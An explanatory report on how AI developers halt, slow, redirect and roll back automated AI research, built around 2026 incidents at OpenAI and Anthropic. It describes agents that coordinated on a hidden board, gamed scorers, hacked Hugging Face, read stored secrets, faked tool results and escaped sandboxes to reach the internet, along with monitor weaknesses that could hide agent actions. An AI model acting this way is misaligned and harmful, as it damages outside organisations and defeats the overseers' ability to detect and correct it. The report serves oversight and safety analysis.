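# Halting, redirecting and reversing automated AI research and development

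## What is automated AI research, and what would it mean to control or reverse it?

Automated AI research and development (automated AI R&D) is the use of AI systems to do the work of building AI, from ideas and code to experiments, training and evaluation. The term covers a wide range of practice. An engineer who asks a chatbot for twenty lines of code automates a sliver of the job, while a system that designed and trained its own successor without human help would have automated all of it. Researchers call the loop in which AI systems keep building better AI systems recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in the mid-1960s and predicted that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. It remained an abstract, futuristic idea until recently, writes Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*

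AI companies now automate part of their AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026. But no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor, as Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, written for the research institute RAND. People still make some of the decisions, and any attempt to see, stop or undo what the AI systems do has to start by identifying which ones.

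### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is essentially a very large set of learned numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model.

Making an AI model starts with ideas, such as a different mix of data or a cheaper way to train. People still dominate this stage. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output and that staff still set the priorities. AI systems do propose experiments once someone has fixed a goal. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which research agents (AI systems that carry out work over many steps, with tools such as code execution) studied an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment and far outscored two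 human researchers. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

An idea then has to be turned into code. At Anthropic, engineers mostly describe the code they want and read the result, and a Claude reviewer also checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws. The volume of code has grown so much that Anthropic calls human review a new bottleneck.

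Researchers test new ideas on small models first, because a full-size run uses a great deal of compute (computing hardware and processing time). They compare variants and extrapolate from the results. Research agents are well suited to this work, since they can score each attempt automatically and try again with almost no human time. One Anthropic employee said that humans have the ideas and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. People choose which experiments to spend compute on and which results to believe.

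The main training run, or pre-training, comes next. The model processes a large amount of text and other data while an algorithm adjusts its weights to improve its predictions. Training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Engineers save copies of the model during the run, called checkpoints, so that they can return to one after a fault. Research agents help to keep jobs running. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Humans still decide whether to commit the compute for a run.

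A model fresh from pre-training predicts text well but follows instructions poorly. Later training (post-training) turns it into an assistant or an agent, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. AI systems now build the practice tasks and grade the attempts, while people choose what the training should reward. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where an employee of a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments, far more than he could have made alone.

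Throughout this process, developers evaluate the model's capabilities, including dangerous ones such as hacking, and its behavior. AI models grade much of the output that people once had to read. Staff then use the results to decide how to proceed, which at OpenAI means whether to "scale, pause, or deploy".

AI companies often deploy a new model internally well before any release. Their staff begin to use it, and it starts to work on its successors. Sarma and colleagues treat this stage as a security problem already, because research agents inside a company have insider-level access to its most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence later systems.

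The real process is messier than this sequence. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists over sixty research tasks. It groups them under deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating rather than by stage of training, partly because the same tasks recur at every stage. It rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works end to end with little or no human involvement). At 3, the AI does large chunks of the task while a person makes the decisions. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves. The step from 3 to 4 matters most for control, because the person then sees most of the work only after the AI has done it.

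### The loop, and why it runs indoors

A better model speeds up the work described above, and that work produces a better model. Chan and colleagues divide this loop into two parts. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI R&D, and the larger workforce builds AI systems that enlarge it again. Older technologies have similar loops (better chips run better chip-design tools), but people remained essential to each cycle. With AI, machines could take over a growing share of the labour. Software improvements feed back fastest because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction.

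A model that is never released to the public can still write code and run experiments for the next one, and researchers often get new models before the public does. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the speed-up METR found came from unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that outsiders struggle to judge the pace of research because most of it happens within the frontier companies, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

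Experts disagree about whether the loop will sharply accelerate progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of improvement had roughly doubled and attributed most of the gain to AI, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR cautioned that its index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement, and that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most useful. A doubling at one company, measured this way, is significant but far short of years of progress in months.

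Chan and colleagues think such an explosion is possible, but they name several obstacles: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute and data, some tasks resist automation, and long training runs take time no matter how clever the researchers are. They think automation could overcome these obstacles, though they call the evidence preliminary and mixed. Others see hype, including Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech quoted in Scientific American, who wrote of big AI companies jumping on a "hype train".

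New data may not settle the argument. Toner and colleagues found that each camp could explain away the other's evidence. People who expect a plateau can say that each newly automated task was unusually easy to specify and check and that the hard ones remain, while people who expect acceleration can say that better tools will soon remove each bottleneck. Under either forecast, a developer needs a working way to stop its research agents, and the disagreement mainly affects how fast it must be able to stop them.

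### Why stopping it is a problem of its own

Companies routinely cancel software projects. Automated research is different, partly because it may progress faster than people can decide what to do about it. Anthropic finished those three internal models within about four months, and a board that meets quarterly would have met once or twice in that time. Legislation is slower still. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments would have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, because progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking.

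People may also lose the chance and the skill to notice faults. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using about three workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, and nobody reads all of the agents' work closely. Skills also fade without use. One Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months. Another wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

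Formal approval alone does not solve this. Conitzer compares it to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, researchers will find it harder to reject a far more capable system's argument that its successor is safe. AI can, however, strengthen oversight in places. Anthropic calculated that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website, bugs that human engineers had let through. Using AI reliably this way remains an unsolved problem, and the people in charge would still need enough skill to tell when the reviewer is wrong.

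### Halting, pacing, redirecting and reversing

In public debate, "pause" tends to refer to several different measures. Halting means stopping a defined activity. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, after some of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then restored the service with additional restrictions. A pause is a halt that someone intends to lift.

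Pacing limits how fast capabilities advance while the work continues. For instance, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider capping how much more capable a company's models may become within a given period. One objection is that only careful developers would comply. Anthropic favours having the option to slow down, but warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it simply lets the least cautious developers catch up.

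Redirecting automated AI research means keeping the researchers and hardware in use but changing what they work on. In the weeks after the July shutdown, OpenAI used most of the compute in its reinforcement-learning experiments on Astra-class models for runs meant to test safety and security improvements.

Reversing means restoring an earlier state. If an agent's change to the training code contains a fault, engineers can perform a rollback, returning to the saved version of the code from before the change and to a checkpoint of the model from before the faulty code ran. A halt alone would leave the fault in place. Later versions of a system can also inherit a fault. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on an agent that could rewrite both a second agent and its own method of improvement. Contaminated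 test tasks led it to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests. Reversing such a change requires finding out when it was introduced and which versions were built on it.

### From signal to restart

Each of these measures needs a signal that something is wrong, a trigger that obliges someone to act on it, a person with the authority to act, a means of stopping, a check that the stop worked, and a condition for restarting. If any one of these fails, the measure fails.

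Suppose a company forbids its research agents to change the tests that score their work. The signal of a violation would be a log entry showing that an agent had edited a test file, but that signal may never appear if the agents can also edit the log. Pu and colleagues warn more generally that a system able to modify its own auditing or rollback procedures can undermine oversight. The trigger would be a rule, agreed beforehand, that any edit to a test file halts the run. Without the rule, engineers will be debating whether a particular edit counts while an expensive run is in progress and a competitor is close behind.

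Someone on duty then needs the authority to stop the run without first tracking down an executive. Such authority is much harder to establish across companies and countries. Anthropic writes that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", and no body exists to adjudicate a pause in frontier AI. Giving this role to a government is also risky, because a badly designed power could let it slow every developer except one it favours.

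A method of stopping AI research has to reach everything it is meant to stop. Shutting down one cluster achieves little if the same agents also run on another. Even a stop that works as designed can miss its purpose, so its wider effects need to be checked. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by more than half, and about 85% of the freed compute went to other models. The restrictions may have succeeded in limiting one risky model, but if the aim had been to slow research overall, they would have achieved very little, and a company that looked only at Astra's compute would not have known.

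The restart condition sets out what the company must show before work resumes. In the edited-test example, the company might have to remove the agents' access to the test files, rerun the affected evaluations and return to a checkpoint from before the edit. Without a written condition, the halt will probably end whenever the pressure to resume grows strong enough, whether or not anyone has fixed the fault.

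## What happened when AI companies halted their own systems in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own training and testing in 2026. Most of these halts came after AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. The largest such incident was the attack on Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier.

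### The attack and the warnings before it

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the safety research group Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to customers, which was running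 without its usual filters against hacking.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve. OpenAI found in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents looked for a way to make the automatic scorer accept a false answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. METR understands that OpenAI used no such check. If so, the agents could have cheated successfully on the first night without attacking Hugging Face.

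Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, collected internal passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours, so a company that needed a day to stop them would have been too late to prevent that access.

OpenAI had much longer than a day. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent posted the first note on an earlier version of the board because it needed a file it could not reach. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the improvised board. Staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

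Then, on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the service that hosted the board. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the service, so they took it offline, rebuilt it and paused some evaluations. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

This short halt may be the most instructive one of the year. OpenAI fixed the flaw that had given the agents administrator access and treated that as enough to restart. But the models still tended to look for one another and for ways around their limits, because training had rewarded it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time that the board existed or why it mattered.

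The board went unnoticed for two weeks, and the tests then continued for more than six weeks while some employees knew about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but it apparently had no rule for when such signals should stop an activity. Its plan after the incident includes writing such rules and deciding who may pause or terminate an activity.

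OpenAI also calculates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the run continued after the alert of 27 June, which came two weeks before the breach. The rules that OpenAI published in August probably matter more, because they make pausing the default. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

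### Ten days to stop one family of models

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the company's systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's cloud, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took control of part of the evaluation's infrastructure. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind, contacted Hugging Face again, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident, an attack that had ended a week earlier.

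OpenAI took longer to stop the models than to stop the test. On 20 July it blocked all runs of ExploitGym and cut the research environment's outbound network access. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack and had locked the weights. On 25 July the company stopped all training and inference (the running of a trained model) for the main model and its derivatives. Staff then found one more checkpoint from the family, still in light use, and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

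Customers saw none of this, and their products kept working. OpenAI at first paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It is now building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by task, agent or type of work. Such tools might have shortened the ten days considerably.

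### The August slowdown

Unlike the earlier halts, OpenAI's next ones were not a response to agents that had already escaped. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI restricted its forthcoming model Astra because of its possible hacking abilities, expanded safety testing, and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

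Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run. It cited the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as its reasons. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment".

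Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but does not say how long the delays were. It does say that the new monitoring has an ongoing need for extra compute, equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

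OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says that new safety and security requirements were in place by then, and that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. In the earlier announcement, OpenAI had promised to gather more evidence of alignment (a model behaving as its developers intend) before going ahead. Neither announcement sets a threshold for this evidence, so outsiders could not have predicted or disputed the restart.

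Some of the evidence is public. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets around them, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried. That is a large improvement on the behaviour that caused the trouble in July. But OpenAI designed the test, ran it in simulation and graded its own model. In addition, the run it restarted was meant for future versions of Astra, and further training could change how they behave.

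### September: a second escape and a shelved model

On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, OpenAI discovered that one of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company paused reinforcement learning and internal inference for its frontier models. This halt was wider than the one in August, when work on smaller runs had continued.

During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The hardening before the August restart had evidently left gaps. OpenAI deserves credit for looking for them and publishing the result, but it would have been better to run the same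 exercise in August, before the large run resumed.

The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. Frontier models now train in an offline environment, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* explains that agents can still practise browsing on stored copies of web pages. The offline condition is stronger than the August one because an outsider could in principle check whether the training environment is connected to the internet. OpenAI's claim about the remaining risk is narrower. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, the company reports finding no easy way for agents to get online and hide what they were doing from its monitors. That doesn't rule out a harder way, or one that the monitors would catch only afterwards.

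In September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI had described Astra as far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within scope, so the improvement apparently did not fully carry over to GPT-6.1. OpenAI caught the problem before any customer used the model, but cancelling a public release does not by itself stop internal use.

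### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic searched for similar incidents in July because of OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber evaluations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside contractor's test environment had a connection that should have been closed. The evaluations dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the earliest case had probably gone undetected for about three months. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported a further case from its own testing.

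Anthropic then paused outside partners' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It also paused the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and settings in which models practise) for several weeks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the safeguards it added before resuming. A classifier now monitors for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must check that the sandbox is sealed before each evaluation and confirm that the tasks are solvable. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or a better classifier.

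Anthropic did not completely stop work on its most capable models. Axios reports that in mid-August the company held that no such pause would be required if its safeguards were followed. METR found that three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training between July and October. The halts made parts of the training process safer, but there is little sign that they slowed the company's overall progress.

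An earlier halt at Anthropic did not follow a public incident. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and models learned to cheat in some of them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty, and each one had to be repaired and pass a new review before it could be used in another training run. The halt had a defined scope and a written standard for release, and Anthropic suspects that it prevented worse incidents. The company also admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use. OpenAI's staff made much the same mistake on 27 June.

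The companies decided on all of these halts themselves, unlike the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which a government ordered. OpenAI did not say in its August announcements which person or committee ordered the pause. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations to its leadership, and a board committee that oversees its safety work.

| Halt | Trigger | Delay before detection | What stopped | What carried on | What allowed a restart |
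|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April, about a month | Faulty training environments outpacing review | Gradual build-up | Changes to production environments | Testing and repair | New review of each repaired environment |
| OpenAI, 5–7 July | Crash of a shared service | Nearly 8 weeks from the first board post | A number of evaluations | Other evaluations | Repair of the flaw behind the administrator access |
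| OpenAI, from 19 July | Alert on its own systems | 8 days from the start of the attack | ExploitGym, then the research models involved | Customer products | Case-by-case clearance under new restrictions |
| OpenAI, two weeks, disclosed 18 August | July attack and early evidence about Astra | No new incident | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Smaller runs, other research, products | Hardened environments and wider monitoring |
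| OpenAI, largest run, until 28 August | Same as above | No new incident | One large reinforcement-learning run | Smaller runs and evaluations | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic, August | Unauthorised access during evaluations | About 3 months for the earliest case | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Other training, products | New classifiers and rules for testers; some environments still paused on 31 August |
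| OpenAI, 20 September – 1 October | A research model's access to the internet | Discovered 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal inference for frontier models | Tests of the defences by AI agents | Offline training, repairs and better monitoring |

### How much outsiders could check

Almost everything known about these halts comes from the companies that carried them out. The main exception is the METR and Redwood investigation, which covers the attack but not the response. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement with OpenAI left out the effectiveness of the safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and the repairs it planned. The investigators therefore could not confirm when OpenAI stopped the research models or whether it found every copy.

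OpenAI also chose the dates that the review covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives these as 7 to 13 July. METR says the period formally began on 26 June, but it had almost no transcripts from before 7 July. On either account, the review excluded the sighting in May and the five and a half hours on 19 July.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that, except where noted, the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions. It took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The authors also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of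 their drafting choices.

The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of them. These agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and METR cannot rule out that the agents misled it deliberately. More than 7% of the transcripts also contained tool results that agents had faked, though the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests. The message count is probably sound, because it comes from a copy of the board. The account of why agents joined the attack deserves less confidence, because it depends more heavily on summaries written by AI.

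A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called for investigators to have much more access and editorial independence, like the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a crash, and for the law to require this if companies refuse. METR considers the investigation an excellent precedent because OpenAI brought in outsiders while its own inquiry was still running and gave them more data when they asked.

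Later disclosures suggest that what happened in July was not an isolated case. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood also published the results of a separate pilot review from earlier in the year, in which they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes by the time training resumed.

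## What can be undone after a halt, and what cannot?

A halt prevents further harm but does not repair harm already done. For example, OpenAI could shut down the models behind the Hugging Face attack, but that could not undo their intrusion into another company's servers. How much a developer can undo depends largely on whether it controls every copy of what it wants to withdraw.

### From a cancelled job to a stolen model

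Cancelling a running job is easy and usually wastes only the compute already used. An agent's permissions are almost as easy to withdraw, although an agent that has copied a password keeps its access until someone changes the password. Engineers can also remove code that has been merged into the shared codebase, because version control stores every earlier state. Removing it gets harder over time as other code comes to depend on it.

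A company can withdraw a model too, if it kept the previous one. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, far too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. This was possible because OpenAI still had the old model and controlled the service that ran the new one. But the rollback could not undo the effects of any bad advice that users had already followed.

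Effects on other people's systems are harder to reverse. An agent that sends an email, deletes a customer's file or breaks into a server has changed something its developer does not own. Lonkar (2026) points out in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that rollback restores an agent's configuration, but some of the agent's actions in the outside world cannot be undone. *Exo* (2026), a design for systems that modify themselves while running, leaves external effects to separate recovery methods for each domain. A bank might reverse a payment, and a hospital might restore a record from its own backup, but the bank or hospital has to notice the problem and cooperate.

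The theft or publication of model weights is close to irreversible, so a halt protects against it only if it comes first. A company can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but it cannot disable a stolen model running on hardware it does not control. A halt also comes too late once a cheaper training method has appeared in a paper, or employees who know it have moved to a competitor, because stopping the project that discovered the method does not stop others from using it.

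Human expertise disappears more slowly, and people can in principle regain it, but not in the few days an emergency allows. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding and their ability to read and debug code, without making them much more efficient on average. These experiments tested whether people form new skills. The evidence that experienced engineers lose skills they already have is mostly testimony, such as that of OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Either problem would make a rollback harder, because someone has to find the fault first.

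### How a rollback works

Much of the work of a rollback has to happen before anything goes wrong. The developer regularly saves versions of its code and models and records each version's lineage, meaning the data, code and earlier models that went into it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends that the lineage link every accepted update to its source, the test results that supported it, whoever verified it, any change in permissions, and everything that later depended on it. Without a record of those later dependencies, a company could delete a faulty dataset and still be running models that had learned from it.

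When someone finds a fault, engineers first trace it to the change that introduced it. They then find everything derived from that change and quarantine it, so that nobody can run it or build on it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends quarantining these descendants and recording their lineage before deleting them, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to reconstruct the incident. The survey also warns that a rollback covers only the descendants someone has discovered, and that these can include cached plans, search indexes and permissions as well as models. A descendant can easily be overlooked, as OpenAI's checkpoint was in July.

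The engineers then return to the last sound version, repair the faulty part and redo the work that came after it. This may take minutes for code, but a model has to be retrained from that version with corrected data or code.

Good records limit how much work a team has to redo after a halt. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) tested this on memos that AI systems produced in stages. When the system kept an explicit record of which pieces depended on which, a change to an intermediate piece carried through to everything that depended on it and left unrelated work unchanged. Agents without such a record could update the final memo, but they were less reliable at keeping the other pieces stable and consistent. Redoing a model takes far more work than redoing a memo, so the savings should be much larger for models.

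An old version also needs new tests before it goes back into service. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with small programs that check whether an agent has permission to act. AI editors repeatedly rewrote the programs to make them run more efficiently. One shortcut was to store the result of a permission check and reuse it until the user's access token changed. This worked until the researchers introduced delegated permission, which someone could revoke without changing the token. The optimised programs then carried on acting after permission was revoked. In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept choosing an unsafe program because it had scored well on the old tests, although the archive contained a correct program in each of those runs. The researchers then rescored the archives with current tests and let the search continue. None of the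 48 final programs was unsafe on those tests, though three still acted without permission in independent tests.

Rejecting bad updates is not enough if the running program is also faulty. In 14 of the comparisons in the same experiments, the running program and all its proposed replacements failed. Returning to the original program restored safety in all 14, while keeping the running program restored it in none. In a separate test, a rule change made every stored version invalid, and the system had to pause until a new one passed. A company with a faulty model would likewise have to choose between running it, running an older one and running none.

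### When the fault is inside a trained model

A flaw in a trained model can't be deleted like a faulty line of code, because training spreads what the model learns across its weights. Bodkin and colleagues note that removing such a flaw requires retraining, and that the flaw may not be detectable.

A harmless example of this comes from OpenAI, which noticed in November 2025 that its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, whose training had accidentally rewarded metaphors about such creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to responses that didn't use the personality, partly because OpenAI reused the models' own outputs as training data. There was no drop in a test score that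 engineers could have traced to a particular change.

OpenAI found the cause only after releasing GPT-5.4. It removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and ended up with the same tendency to mention goblins. In Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction telling the model not to mention them. This suppressed the behavior but didn't change the weights, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblin references. A subtler flaw, such as a tendency to write slightly weaker security checks, could have spread much further before anyone investigated.

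Other flaws weaken the methods developers use to find flaws. Developers often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs that it intends to misbehave. If training scores that reasoning directly, the model may learn to write reasoning that merely looks harmless. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the reasoning to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Later models could partly inherit the problem if Anthropic used reasoning from these three models to start their training. Redwood speculates that one person should have needed a few hours to notice the error when it affected Opus and Sonnet.

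OpenAI has made the same kind of mistake, and discovered it by building a tool that detects such errors and scanning its past training runs, as Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains. Such a scan requires records of those runs, so good records help a company detect a flaw as well as repair it.

### An illustrative example: sixty days of delay

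Suppose, for illustration, that a research agent makes a faulty change to the training code on day 0, just after the company has finished a new internal model. The company finishes a new version every 14 days, each built on the last, and keeps every version in use as a research agent. Someone finds the fault on day 60. By then the company has finished four affected versions, on days 14, 28, 42 and 56, and is four days into training a fifth.

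The company has to go back to the version from day 0. Rebuilding the four versions in order, at the same pace, would take another 56 days. The company could probably save time by combining the four rounds of improvements in a single run. But versions built two weeks apart would normally share one pre-trained model, and if the fault were in that model, the company would have to repeat the pre-training as well.

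The affected models' own work also needs checking. The first model has been writing code and running experiments for 46 days, the second for 32, the third for 18 and the fourth for 4, for a combined total of 100 days of suspect work.

| Day on which someone finds the fault | Finished versions affected | Days of suspect work by those versions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 2 | 18 |
| 60 | 4 | 100 |
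| 120 | 8 | 456 |

Doubling the delay from 60 to 120 days doubles the number of affected versions but multiplies the suspect work by more than four, because there are more versions and the early ones have been working for longer. If the company retired each version when the next arrived, the suspect work would grow only in proportion to the delay. Real companies may also release internal versions less often. At Anthropic's recent pace, a 60-day delay would affect one or two versions.

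### Gates that accept or revert

A developer can also try to keep faulty updates out with an accept-or-revert gate, which runs a fixed set of tests on each proposed update and keeps the previous version unless the update passes.

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds such a gate into a system that automates safety training. In each round, the system attacks the current model with jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules), trains candidate models on the attacks that worked, and tests the results. A candidate passes only if attacks succeed less often than they did against the current model and its scores for following instructions and for answering harmless requests are at most three percentage points below the original model's. The passing candidate with the largest safety gain becomes the target of the next round. If none passes, the loop ends.

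Comparing each update with the original model is sensible, because if each round measured helpfulness against the previous winner, three rounds could lose nine points without failing the gate. The gate also rejected updates in practice. One version of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, scored six points below the original on following instructions, so the system trained it further, and a later checkpoint passed with a loss of two points.

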